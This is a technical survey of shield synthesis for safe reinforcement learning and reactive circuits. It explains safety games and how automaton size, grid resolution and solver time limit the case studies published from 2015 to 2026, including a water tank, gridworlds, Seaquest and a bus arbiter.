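# How large shield synthesis has been taken in published case studies, and what stops it

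## How a shield is computed, and which sizes can be counted

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Errors can be dangerous when the agent controls a drone or a power converter. Designers can make crashes rarer by penalizing them, but the agent will still try dangerous actions while it explores, and it is not guaranteed to have stopped by the end of training. A shield is a component that blocks those actions. It allows only actions after which, according to a model of the environment, the agent can still stay safe whatever happens next.

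In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shielding from earlier work on reactive systems (programs that respond continuously to inputs) and described two places for the shield. It can sit before the agent and give it a list of permitted actions at every step, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. Both versions use the same computation, so placement does not affect size.

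Computing a shield requires looking ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. At the edge, no action can prevent the fall, so the shield has to slow the car down well before that. Working out how early it must act means solving a game against the environment, and the size of that game largely determines whether anyone can compute the shield.

### From the rule to the allowed actions

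Researchers often write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A translation program turns the formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state once the run breaks the rule. The automaton's states record whatever earlier steps matter to the rule. "The tank never overflows" can be checked at each step separately, so it needs only one state plus the error state, while "a valve, once opened, stays open for three seconds" needs extra states to count the seconds.

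The second ingredient is the abstraction, a finite model of the environment. It must include every behaviour relevant to safety, or the shield will be unsafe. It may also include behaviours that cannot occur, though these make the shield stricter than necessary. The model can leave out features that don't affect safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the temperature and the destination as examples for a delivery drone.

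The safety game has one state for every pair of an automaton state and an abstraction state. In this two-player game, the controller tries to stay in safe states forever against a worst-case environment. A solver runs a fixpoint iteration that starts with W₀, the set of states that do not themselves break the rule. At each step, Wᵢ₊₁ keeps only the states of Wᵢ that have at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in Wᵢ. When the set stops changing, the remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

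In an invented example, a kiln has four temperature readings and a heater that the controller switches on or off at each step. The rule allows a hot reading but never two in a row, so its automaton has two ordinary states ("last reading hot" and "last reading not hot") and an error state. Switching the heater on raises the reading by one level. Switching it off usually cools the kiln, but stored heat may raise a warm kiln to hot, and a hot kiln may stay hot.

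| Game state | Heater on leads to | Heater off leads to | Removed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| cool | mild | cool | never |
| mild | warm | cool or mild | never |
| warm | hot | mild or hot | sweep 2 |
| hot | error | warm or error | sweep 1 |
| error | error | error | unsafe from the start |

The first sweep removes hot, because a second hot reading is certain with the heater on and possible with it off. The second sweep removes warm, which stayed in the set during the first because hot was still there when that sweep began. The third sweep changes nothing, so cool and mild form the winning region. The shield allows both actions in cool and only "off" in mild. A rule that permits one hot reading therefore produces a shield that never lets the kiln get even warm, because the model does not guarantee that a hot kiln will cool in time. A real kiln might do so 99 times in 100, but a worst-case game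 does not take probability into account.

### What the sizes are made of

Game size is the number of states in the safety game. It is at most |Q| × |Q_M|, where |Q| is the number of states in the automaton and |Q_M| is the number in the abstraction. For a rule without memory, |Q| is one, not counting the error state, so the game is the same size as the abstraction.

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) puts the worst case for the first factor at a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) splits this growth into two steps. Translating the formula gives an automaton of exponential size, which may have several possible next states for the same input. A game needs a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one. The standard way to get one is to let each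 new state stand for a set of old states, and m old states have 2^m subsets. Taken literally, these bounds mean that a formula of length 5 could lead to 2^5 = 32 states in the first step and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, in the second. Everyday safety rules need not come near this bound, but no translation method avoids it for every formula.

The second factor depends on the environment. A gridworld already has finitely many positions, but a ball's position in flight or a car's speed varies continuously. The usual remedy is to divide the continuous state space into a grid of cells, each of which the game treats as a single state. The side length of a cell is called the granularity, written γ. The number of intervals in each dimension is its range divided by γ, rounded up. Multiplying these numbers together, and by the number of values of each discrete variable, gives the number of cells. Halving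 γ in k dimensions multiplies this total by 2^k. With 100 intervals per dimension, there are 10^4 cells in two dimensions, 10^8 in four and 10^12 in six. One byte per cell can record which of eight actions the shield allows, so the four-dimensional table takes 100 megabytes and the six-dimensional one a terabyte, not counting any stored transitions.

A grid also needs a transition relation, which lists the cells the system can reach from each cell under each action. Each cell contains infinitely many states, and for general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, no algorithm can decide exactly which cells are reachable from them. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, therefore simulate the system from a regular pattern of sample states in each cell, called supporting points. With n points per dimension, a k-dimensional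 cell has n^k of them, so the number of simulations is at least cells × actions × n^k. For 10^8 cells in four dimensions, two actions and n = 3, that is about 16 billion.

Sampling can miss a transition, in which case the model is not a strict abstraction and only statistical evidence supports the resulting shield. Tools that compute a guaranteed superset of the reachable cells allow a proof, but they are slower, and the transitions they add in error can leave the controller without any safe cell.

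Once all of a game's transitions are listed, solving it takes comparatively little time, which grows linearly with the number of transitions. In the backward method that Koenighofer and colleagues describe, the solver starts from the unsafe states, follows transitions in reverse and removes each action that may lead into a removed state. When a state has no actions left, the solver removes that state too and then follows its incoming transitions. A simpler program sweeps over the whole grid until a sweep removes nothing. It makes one check per cell in each sweep, so 200 sweeps over a million cells take 200 million checks, each of which goes through the cell's actions and successors. The number of sweeps depends on how many steps before the accident the danger begins. In the kiln it began two steps before, and the solver needed two sweeps plus a third to confirm that there was nothing left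 to remove.

Even an algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of transitions can be slow, because that number can be very large. Zhu and colleagues point out that it grows exponentially with the number of input and output variables, so 20 yes-or-no variables can give every state about a million outgoing transitions. They use symbolic solving instead, which represents whole sets of states as compressed logical formulas (binary decision diagrams) without listing the states. This method loses the linear bound but usually performs better. On 395 benchmark formulas, with 60 seconds for each and 8 GB of memory, they solved 339 symbolically and 159 with an explicit list of transitions.

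### Three limits and their signs

Synthesis can fail at the automaton, the environment model or the solver, and each kind of failure shows up differently in a paper's results.

When the automaton grows too large, translating the formula exhausts time or memory before any game exists. This happened to the symbolic tool of Zhu and colleagues as their formulas got longer. Its lead over the other tools shrank because the program that builds the automata could no longer finish. On the same benchmark, their explicit solver had its automaton but spent most of its time writing the game out as logical clauses, so the obstacle was the size of the game rather than the translation. The same set of formulas can therefore hit different limits in different tools. If a rule has no memory, automaton growth can be ruled out as the explanation from the start.

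Grid resolution limits shield synthesis when a coarse grid marks every state unsafe and a fine one is too large or too slow to build. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the coarse-grid problem. A point circles the origin of a plane at a constant distance, and a disc-shaped obstacle sits in the middle. A point that starts outside the disc never enters it, so the system is safe there. The plane is divided into a grid of 16 cells, each one unit wide, and the cells that touch the disc are unsafe. Each remaining cell contains some point whose next position falls in an unsafe cell, so the iteration removes one cell after another until none is left. If the point is described by angle and radius instead, a coarse grid suffices, because the radius never changes and the cell borders run parallel to the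 motion. The square grid failed because it fit the motion poorly. Finer square cells could also have worked, but more of them would have been needed.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *Uppaal Coshy*, a paper on a synthesis tool, that a coarser grid may still yield a shield for their bouncing ball, but a less permissive one. A shield that exists at a given γ may therefore forbid many harmless actions.

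Computing a grid's transition relation belongs under resolution because the work depends on the choice of γ and n. The time it takes is still worth reporting separately from solving time wherever a paper's data allow. Solving is the limit only when the complete game has been built and the iteration then runs out of time or memory. If a paper reports only a total time for building and solving, readers cannot tell which was slow.

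### Why published figures are hard to compare

Even the kiln game has three correct sizes. Three automaton states times four readings make 12 game states. Merging the four pairs that contain the error state into one leaves 9. Four of the other pairs can never occur, such as a cool kiln whose last reading was hot, and leaving them out gives 5. Published work often leaves the choice of count implicit. For example, the 602 states that Alshiekh and colleagues give for their water tank are counted after merging the error states, and also merging those in which the environment has departed from the abstraction, which the controller wins automatically.

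Cell counts can also be ambiguous. The 2025 bouncing ball has 1300 intervals of velocity, 550 of height and two values for whether the ball has stopped, which gives 1300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. Half of these need almost no work from the solver, because every cell in which the ball has stopped is unsafe by definition. For the same ball and the same cell width of 0.02, Brorholt and colleagues counted about 900,000 cells in 2023. Their 2023 model describes the ball by height and velocity alone, so its count should be compared with the 715,000 cells in the other half of the 2025 grid. The earlier grid was therefore larger, and it must have covered a wider range of heights or velocities. Leaving a variable out of the grid also reduces the count, but Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. In the same paper, they compress the finished shield for the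 ball to 2,972 rectangular regions, which measures how compactly the shield can be stored, not how large a game the tool solved.

Symbolic methods measure an automaton's size by the number of Boolean variables that describe its states. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (2020) notes that an explicit automaton can be exponentially larger than its symbolic equivalent. Twenty variables can represent about a million states, or only a few hundred if most combinations never arise.

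Reported times have the same problem. Alshiekh and colleagues report the time taken to synthesise a shield from an abstraction they already had, and they give no state counts alongside the times for their gridworlds. The 2023 tables of Brorholt and colleagues give one time per row, which combines simulation and solving. That time rises with n even when the number of cells stays fixed, so simulation must account for a good part of it, but the tables don't show how much. The machines also differ (an Intel Core i7-4790K with 16 GB of memory in 2017, an AMD Ryzen 7 5700X with 33 GiB in 2023), but by far less than the sizes of the games.

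The largest figure in this literature comes from Koenighofer and colleagues, who write that current shielding handles environments with billions of states. They cite a 2020 paper on probabilistic shields for this claim, but give no running time or machine. Such a shield typically bounds the chance of an accident within a fixed number of steps, which is a different computation from solving a safety game.

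## The first case studies: a water tank, gridworlds, driving and Seaquest

The experiments that brought shielding into reinforcement learning were small. Alshiekh and colleagues reported them in a 2017 preprint and presented a revised version at the AAAI conference in 2018. Across the two versions, they shielded agents in six environments. Every synthesis time they report is under seven seconds on one desktop machine with 16 GB of memory. They counted the game states of only one environment, a water tank, which is small enough to work through by hand.

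### The water tank

The tank holds up to 100 litres of hot water. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The agent operates the valve and tries to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, half of the wear rule is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), where G means "always" and each X moves one second ahead. So if the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

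The safety automaton tracks the hold time with six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The abstraction has 100 states, one per litre of water, which makes 6 × 100 = 600 pairs. The two merged states, one for errors and one "always won" state for departures from the model, bring the total to 602.

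The automaton treats levels from 1 to 99 litres as safe. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 litres if nobody draws water, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, in which up to 3 litres may drain away, so an open valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres.

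The same arithmetic, in whole litres, finds the states from which the controller can no longer guarantee safety:

| Valve has been | Settings the rule permits next | Levels already lost |
|---|---|---|
| closed for 3 s or more | open or closed | none |
| open for 1 s | open | 96 to 99 |
| open for 2 s | open | 98 and 99 |
| open for 3 s or more | open or closed | none |
| closed for 1 s | closed | 1 and 2 |
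| closed for 2 s | closed | 1 |

These nine states and the six with less than a litre in the tank make 15 losing states out of 600. This fits the published description, in which most states are winning and a few are not. The fixpoint iteration needs two sweeps to find the nine and a third to confirm that there are no more, the same number as for the kiln. The game is larger than the kiln's, but it needs no more sweeps because the controller is never committed for more than two further seconds. Synthesis took less than a second.

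Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents on the tank with two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

### How the tank's game would grow

The paper does not vary the size of the tank problem, but the size of its game can be calculated for longer hold times. A hold time of k seconds takes 2k automaton states, so the game has 200k + 2 states. This number grows slowly, reaching 6,002 at a hold time of 30 seconds.

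At 50 seconds the game still has only 10,002 states, but no shield exists. A single opening of the valve could let in 100 litres, so once the controller has closed the valve it can never safely reopen it, and the tank may then drain. The original game also becomes unwinnable if the outflow can reach 1.5 litres per second, because the level may then fall even with the valve open. A faster computer would not help in either case. Synthesis may return no shield because the task itself is impossible under worst-case assumptions.

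Adding tanks has a much larger effect. If one rule covers two tanks, for instance that their valves must never be open together, the game has to track both and has about 600² = 360,000 states. With three tanks it has 600³, or about 2.2 × 10⁸. The number of transitions grows even faster. One tank has about 2,000, counting every possible change of level under every setting the rule permits, so three tanks have up to 8 billion. An explicit list at four bytes per transition would take 32 GB, twice the memory of the machine that Alshiekh and colleagues used.

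All this applies only if something links the tanks. Three tanks with separate rules can have three separate shields, with 3 × 602 = 1,806 states in total. So it is worth checking whether the rule has to involve all the components at once before building a product of this kind.

### Synthesis times without state counts

In the gridworlds, a robot moves one cell north, south, east or west per step. It must visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or an opponent. The preprint's 9×9 grid also has four bombs, and the robot may not stay on one for more than two consecutive steps. Counting those steps takes three automaton states besides the error state. The 15×9 grid has no bombs, but an opponent circles its centre. For the conference version, Alshiekh and colleagues dropped the bomb rule and the arcade game Seaquest, and added an 18×5 maze modelled on Pac-Man, in which the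 agent must visit every field without meeting a moving ghost.

| Environment | Time in the 2017 preprint | Time in the 2018 version | Game states reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | under 1 s | under 1 s | 602 |
| 9×9 grid | 2 s, with bombs | under 2 s, without bombs | none |
| 15×9 grid with opponent | 0.6 s | under 2 s | none |
| Car in a 480×480-pixel arena | 2 s | 2 s | none |
| Seaquest | none reported | left out | none |
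| 18×5 maze with ghost | not yet included | under 7 s | none |

Neither version of the paper gives the number of states in the games, but the authors released their code and input files, so a reader could in principle rebuild the games and count the states. For the grids, the layouts give rough upper bounds. The 9×9 grid has 81 cells and no opponent, so with three automaton states its game needs at most 243 states. In the 15×9 grid, the robot and the opponent can each occupy at most 135 cells, which gives at most 18,225 pairs of positions. The true number is probably far lower, because the opponent keeps to a loop.

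Going by these bounds, the 9×9 grid may well have been the smaller game, yet it took 2 seconds and the 15×9 grid took 0.6. The maze, with at most 90² = 8,100 pairs of positions, took longest of all. Solving a game of 243 states should take a small fraction of a second, so most of the reported time probably went into something else, such as starting the tool or translating the input. The bomb rule may have slowed down the 9×9 grid. Its removal in 2018 could have settled the question, but the 2018 results give only a shared upper limit of 2 seconds for both grids. Extrapolating from any of these times to larger games would be a mistake.

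The gridworld experiments are more informative about learning. The shield was placed after the agent, which submitted either one action or a ranking of three. Given a ranking, the shield executed the highest-ranked safe action, and the agent could learn about several actions from one step. In the 15×9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for the rejected ones found the best path. The other shielded agents settled on a worse route. Only the unshielded agents collected negative rewards.

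### What a shield can leave out

Alshiekh and colleagues claim that the computation needed to build a shield depends on the complexity of the rule and on "a very abstract version of the system". Parts of the state that are irrelevant to safety should not add to it. This is true of the algorithm, since the game is built only from the safety automaton and the abstraction. It is less obvious that tasks people care about have small abstractions. None of the experiments tests the claim directly by enlarging the environment while keeping the abstraction fixed, but several use abstractions that leave out much of the state.

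To plan a complete tour of the maze, a model has to record which fields the agent has already visited. With 50 open fields, there are 2⁵⁰ possible records, about 10¹⁵. These records don't affect whether the ghost can catch the agent, so the safety game needs only the positions of the agent and the ghost. The tank's shield likewise ignores how heating cost depends on the water level, which the designers did not know and the agent had to learn.

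The self-driving car example leaves out more and is harder to assess. The car drives clockwise around a block in the middle of its arena, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. Its state is two coordinates and a heading. A grid with one cell per pixel and one per 7.5 degrees of heading would have 480 × 480 × 48 cells, about 11 million. In the conference version, the shield receives only yes-or-no signals from eight sensors spaced around the car, which have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Each sensor triggers when a wall is less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

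The geometry explains why such crude signals can be enough. At 7.5 degrees per step, a quarter turn takes 12 steps and carries the car about 23 pixels forward. A car that drives straight at a wall and starts turning at the first signal has more than 30 pixels to spare, if we ignore its length. But the signals do not show how far into the 60-pixel band the car has come. A worst-case model built on them alone would have to include the possibility that the wall is directly ahead, which would leave no safe action. The abstraction must therefore contain some further fact about distance or steering. Neither version of the paper gives the abstraction's states or transitions, so a reader cannot check from the text whether it is sound or how large a game the 2 seconds refer to.

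In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and picks up divers. The learning agent saw only the screen, 210 × 160 pixels with three colour channels, and no one could solve a synthesis game over all such images. Alshiekh and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing two simple rules: the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without a diver while it still has enough oxygen. To enforce both, the shield needs only the depth, the remaining oxygen and the number of divers on board.

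A game over these three quantities is small. With 64 oxygen levels, 100 depths and a yes-or-no entry for divers (invented but plausible numbers), the abstraction has 12,800 states. The planning is also simple, because a submarine 20 steps below the surface has to start rising while it still has 20 steps' worth of oxygen. The shielded agent broke neither rule and scored about the same as without the shield.

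The experiment was easier than it may look, for two reasons. The shield took its three inputs from the game simulator's internal state, so nobody had to work out how to read depth or oxygen off the screen. A real submarine would need instruments to measure these, and the guarantee would depend on their accuracy. The rules also ignore the enemies, so the shield would not have stopped the agent from steering into a shark.

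Later researchers did include the enemies. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) adds "not hit" to rules about oxygen and divers, and so does *RECREG* (2026). The longer rule barely affects the automaton, which has five states in *RECREG*. A separate rule there, that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, has an automaton with 32 states, roughly one per step of the deadline, much like the valve's hold time. The enemies would instead enlarge the environment model. On a coarse grid of 20 by 10 positions, each enemy multiplies the number of states by 200, and four enemies multiply it by 1.6 billion. For the rule with enemies, *RECREG* checks 30 steps ahead instead of planning for an unlimited future.

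So the paper's claim still holds, but its value depends heavily on the choice of rule. In Seaquest, leaving the enemies out of the rule made the abstraction small, but it also meant that the shield ignored the most obvious danger in the game.

### Who supplies the model

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that someone has to provide a model, meaning at least an approximate account of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, and that the effort is worthwhile because shielded agents also tend to learn faster. The model for the gridworlds took almost no work, since the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment. For the tank, an engineer would need to know the limits on inflow and outflow. The car required a judgement about steering and distances that the paper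 does not explain.

An error in the model can disable the shield. Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second instead of 2. Opening it at 93 litres may then add 9 litres in three seconds and flood the tank. The abstraction rules out a rise of 3 litres in one second, so when one occurs, the game moves to its "always won" state, from which every action counts as safe. This convention makes sense for synthesis, because no controller can guarantee anything if the environment can behave in any way. In operation, however, it means the shield stops restraining the agent just when its assumptions have failed. An engineer could have the same event trigger an alarm or an emergency stop, but the published construction doesn't include this.

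Koenighofer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, stress the same dependence on the model. Synthesis times do not show this dependence, because leaving a variable out of the abstraction shortens them whether or not the variable was essential.

A shield's size can also affect the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that learning algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one, but the proof assumes that the agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For the tank, the agent would have to know how long the valve has held its current setting. If the rule has no memory and the current observation already identifies the abstraction state, the agent needs no extra input.

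*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) reuses the tank and the car to test shields that start without a supplied model. One of its measures is the number of training episodes in which the agent does something undesired. A shield computed from a sound abstraction would keep that number at zero from the first episode. The experimenters still had to do some modelling by hand, removing hidden randomness from the benchmarks and dividing the shield's observations into discrete values.

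## Bus arbiters and formula patterns: when the specification automaton grows

The first shields were built for circuits rather than learning agents. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) attached a small component to hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full. This component, the shield, reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output in the same time step. They did not model an environment, so any input may arrive at any time, and every state of the game comes from the specification or the shield's own bookkeeping. Their benchmarks are therefore useful for studying the effects of a growing specification automaton.

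The smallest benchmark is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads may never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also have red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. Only this last rule needs memory, and it gives the automaton three ordinary states: highway green, farm road green and both red.

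A larger benchmark is an arbiter for the AMBA bus, a standard connection between the parts of a chip. The arbiter decides which part may use the bus. Guarantee 3 in its specification requires that once a locked burst of four transfers starts, no other access may start until the burst is over. The automaton has an idle state and four states that count down the remaining transfers.

### Why rules multiply and deadlines add

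To enforce several rules together, the tool runs their automata side by side. Each state of the combined automaton records the current state of each one, so the numbers of states multiply. Guarantees 1 and 2 of the arbiter together have 5 states, or 4 ordinary states if one of the 5 is the error state. Guarantee 3 has 5 ordinary states, so all three could need 4 × 5 = 20, plus an error state. Bloem and colleagues report 12 states, presumably because some combinations never occur. Rules about the same signals often overlap in this way, so the product is only an upper limit.

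A deadline, like the water tank's hold time, adds one state per step, because the automaton has to count the steps that remain. A single deadline therefore adds few states, but the state counts for separate deadlines multiply, as they do for any other rules. If five parts of a chip each had to get the bus within 16 steps of asking, the automaton would need up to 17⁵ states, about 1.4 million.

### What the shield has to remember about the circuit

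A circuit keeps running from its own internal state after the shield has changed its output. Suppose the farm road has green and a faulty controller switches both roads to green. The shield can send red to both. But the controller may have been about to keep the farm road green or to turn it red, and its next outputs depend on which. If the shield follows the wrong case, it may change later outputs that were fine.

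Bloem and colleagues therefore make the shield track every permitted possibility at once and drop those that later outputs rule out. Each state of the shield's monitor is a set of automaton states, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets. The monitor also counts how many more steps the shield may deviate from the circuit, up to k after an error. If a second error occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rule but no longer limits how much it deviates from the circuit's output. One more bit records whether the shield's output differed from the circuit's in the last step.

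For the traffic lights with k = 1, six sets of states can arise. With two counter values and the fail-safe state, the monitor has 6 × 2 + 1 = 13 states. The extra bit doubles this number, and the automaton has four states, including the error state, so the game has at most 13 × 2 × 4 = 104 states. In general, when no part of the rule has been verified beforehand, an automaton with n states gives a game of at most ((k + 1) × 2ⁿ + 1) × 2 × n states. With k = 1, this limit is about 197,000 for an automaton of 12 states and about 772 million for one of 23.

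The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to compute. After optimization, it has 5 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 41 logic gates. Five latches can represent 32 states, but most are unreachable or equivalent, and the shield needs only three.

For some rules, no k is large enough. Suppose a circuit must choose one of two output patterns at the start and keep to it forever, and its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick a pattern. If the circuit then follows the other one, the shield must override it at every later step because of a single error. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017), a longer journal treatment, added "admissible" shields for such cases, which recover as soon as the circuit's behaviour allows. It also replaced the counter with a yes-or-no variable and used a different kind of game that yields the smallest possible k directly.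 The construction still uses sets of states, and the game can still have (2 × 2ⁿ) × 2 × n states. In response to this exponential growth, Könighofer and colleagues argue that critical rules are usually simple and that the complexity of the circuit does not matter.

### Where the arbiter's shields timed out

Bloem and colleagues tested their 2015 tool on growing sets of the arbiter's guarantees. They ran it on a machine with an Intel i5-3320M processor and 8 GB of memory, with a time limit of one hour.

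| Guarantees enforced | Automaton states | Inputs | Outputs | Smallest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 3 | 6 | unknown | over 3,600 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 3 | 7 | unknown | over 3,600 s |
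| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 3 | 6 | unknown | over 3,600 s |

These automata are tiny, and their size alone does not explain the synthesis times. Two of the rule sets have 12 states each, yet synthesis took a tenth of a second for one and ran out of time for the other. The first has 3 output signals and the second has 7. In every game state, the solver has to consider each combination of inputs, circuit outputs and the shield outputs that could replace them. With 3 inputs, that makes 2⁹ = 512 cases for 3 outputs and 2¹⁷ = 131,072 for 7.

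Bloem and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the combined numbers of states and signals. The search for k may also have contributed. The tool tries k = 1 first and raises it after each failure, but a failure does not show whether a larger k would work or no k would. A timeout could therefore come from one game that was too large or from a series of failed attempts. The published times do not distinguish these cases, or separate the time spent building the sets from the time spent solving the game. They exclude the translation of formulas because the tool takes its rules as ready-made automata, so the doubly exponential worst case for translation played no part in the timeouts.

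A shield for a learning agent avoids most of this growth. The agent chooses its next action from the state that the corrected action led to, so the shield doesn't have to track what the agent might have intended. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the largest of the arbiter's automata would give a game of 23 states, each with 2⁹ combinations of inputs and outputs. That is fewer than 12,000 transitions, which a solver should handle almost instantly. The arbiter synthesis timed out because the shield also had to guarantee that it would return control to the circuit quickly.

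### Long deadlines

The second set of measurements uses ten formula patterns that are common in verification. Bloem and colleagues added deadlines to the patterns that require only that something happen eventually. Pattern 8 requires that if q ever happens, p must follow. Pattern 10 requires that whenever q holds and r does not, p must come before r.

| Pattern | Deadline in steps | Automaton states | Time | Gates in the shield |
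|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 19 | 0.03 s | 162 |
| 8 | 64 | 67 | 0.37 s | 349 |
| 8 | 256 | 259 | 34 s | 890 |
| 10 | 12 | 14 | 5.4 s | 2,901 |
| 10 | 14 | 16 | 38 s | 6,020 |
| 10 | 16 | 18 | 377 s | 13,140 |

In both patterns, the automaton gains one state for each step added to the deadline, but synthesis times differ greatly. An automaton with 259 states has about 10⁷⁸ sets of states, so synthesis for pattern 8 can only have finished because very few of those sets arise. For pattern 10, adding two states multiplied the time by seven, and adding two more multiplied it by ten. At that rate, 20 states would take about an hour.

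Bloem and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the monitor's sets suggest a reason. A plain deadline for p can be broken only at its last step, when p is the only correct output, so the monitor has only one case to track. Under pattern 10, a circuit that controls r can produce r too early at any point in the wait. The monitor must then track both the case where p has just occurred and the case where the wait continues, and such alternatives can accumulate.

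### Rules about numbers

All these rules concern signals that are either on or off, but a robot's sensors report distances. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends shields to rules that compare numbers. The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that states which combinations of values are arithmetically possible. An ordinary synthesis tool can then solve the game.

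*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. At each step, the environment picks a whole number x and the controller answers with a whole number y. If x is less than 2, y must be greater than 1 at the next step. If x is 2 or more, y must be less than x in the same step. The rule contains three comparisons: x < 2, y > 1 and y < x.

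| Environment picks | y > 1 and y < x | y > 1 and y ≥ x | y ≤ 1 and y < x | y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 2 | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| x = 2 | impossible | possible | possible | impossible |
| x > 2 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

Three comparisons have 2³ = 8 combinations of truth values. Each move of the environment leaves the controller some set of these combinations to choose from, and there are 2⁸ = 256 candidate sets. An arithmetic solver has to check which of these sets some value of x produces, and here only three occur. In general, n comparisons have 2ⁿ combinations and 2^(2ⁿ) candidate sets, which is 65,536 sets for four comparisons and about 4.3 billion for five. Testing them one by one soon becomes impractical, even if few of them occur.

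This growth is separate from the automaton's. The replacement adds signals but doesn't change the rule's timing, so the automaton doesn't have to count more steps. The arbiter tests suggest that extra signals can make synthesis as hard as extra steps do.

The example also has no shield. The environment can pick 1 and then 2, after which y must be a whole number strictly between 1 and 2, and there is none. If fractions were allowed, the controller could answer 1.5 every time. Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) present a method for finding such explanations automatically. It writes out the rule for one step, then two, and so on, and uses a solver to search for environment moves that defeat every possible response. An engineer who gets no shield can then see that the rule itself is at fault.

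### A robot that must not repeat itself

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to a simulated robot that steers among unknown obstacles using 23 distance readings. Their collision rule needs no memory. If a reading falls below a threshold, the robot may not turn or drive that way. This rule alone made the robot oscillate in front of obstacles, so they added a second rule, which forbids repeating a recent action in nearly the same position. The shield keeps a queue of recent positions and actions, rounded to grid cells.

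An automaton for this queue would have to track 5¹³ possible action histories, about 1.2 billion, because each of the 13 entries can hold any of 5 action cells. That is before counting positions. Kim and colleagues avoid listing these histories by treating the queue's contents as another input that the environment controls. They then check whether a safe action exists for every observation and every possible queue. The check is conservative, because a rule can fail it due to a queue that the robot could never produce.

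They also ran 500 episodes for each of nine settings without checking first, and counted those in which the shield found no safe action.

| Queue length | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer queue blocks more actions, and a finer action grid leaves more of them free. With 100 queue entries and 30 grid cells, no episode failed, yet the check showed that the rule could still leave the robot without a safe action. One reason may be that 100 entries are enough to block all 30 cells in one position, which 13 entries cannot do.

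An agent without access to its distance readings collided in 78% of runs and reached its target in 22%. Shielding it with the collision rule eliminated collisions and raised its success rate to 40%. With both rules, it succeeded in 47% of runs and collided in 1%. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the limited number of distance sensors. They report neither automaton sizes nor the time the check took, so it is unclear how close the check came to a limit.

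### Whether automaton growth has stopped a learning study

So far, the failures have been on specification benchmarks, with the arbiter's guarantees and the long formulas on which the tool of Zhu and colleagues ran out of time. Alshiekh and colleagues and Kim and colleagues obtained shields for all their learning experiments. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) also obtained theirs in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they used shields with numerical rules on agents that had already been trained. Their difficulty came at run time, when consulting the shield at every step caused an overhead of 31 to 40 times.

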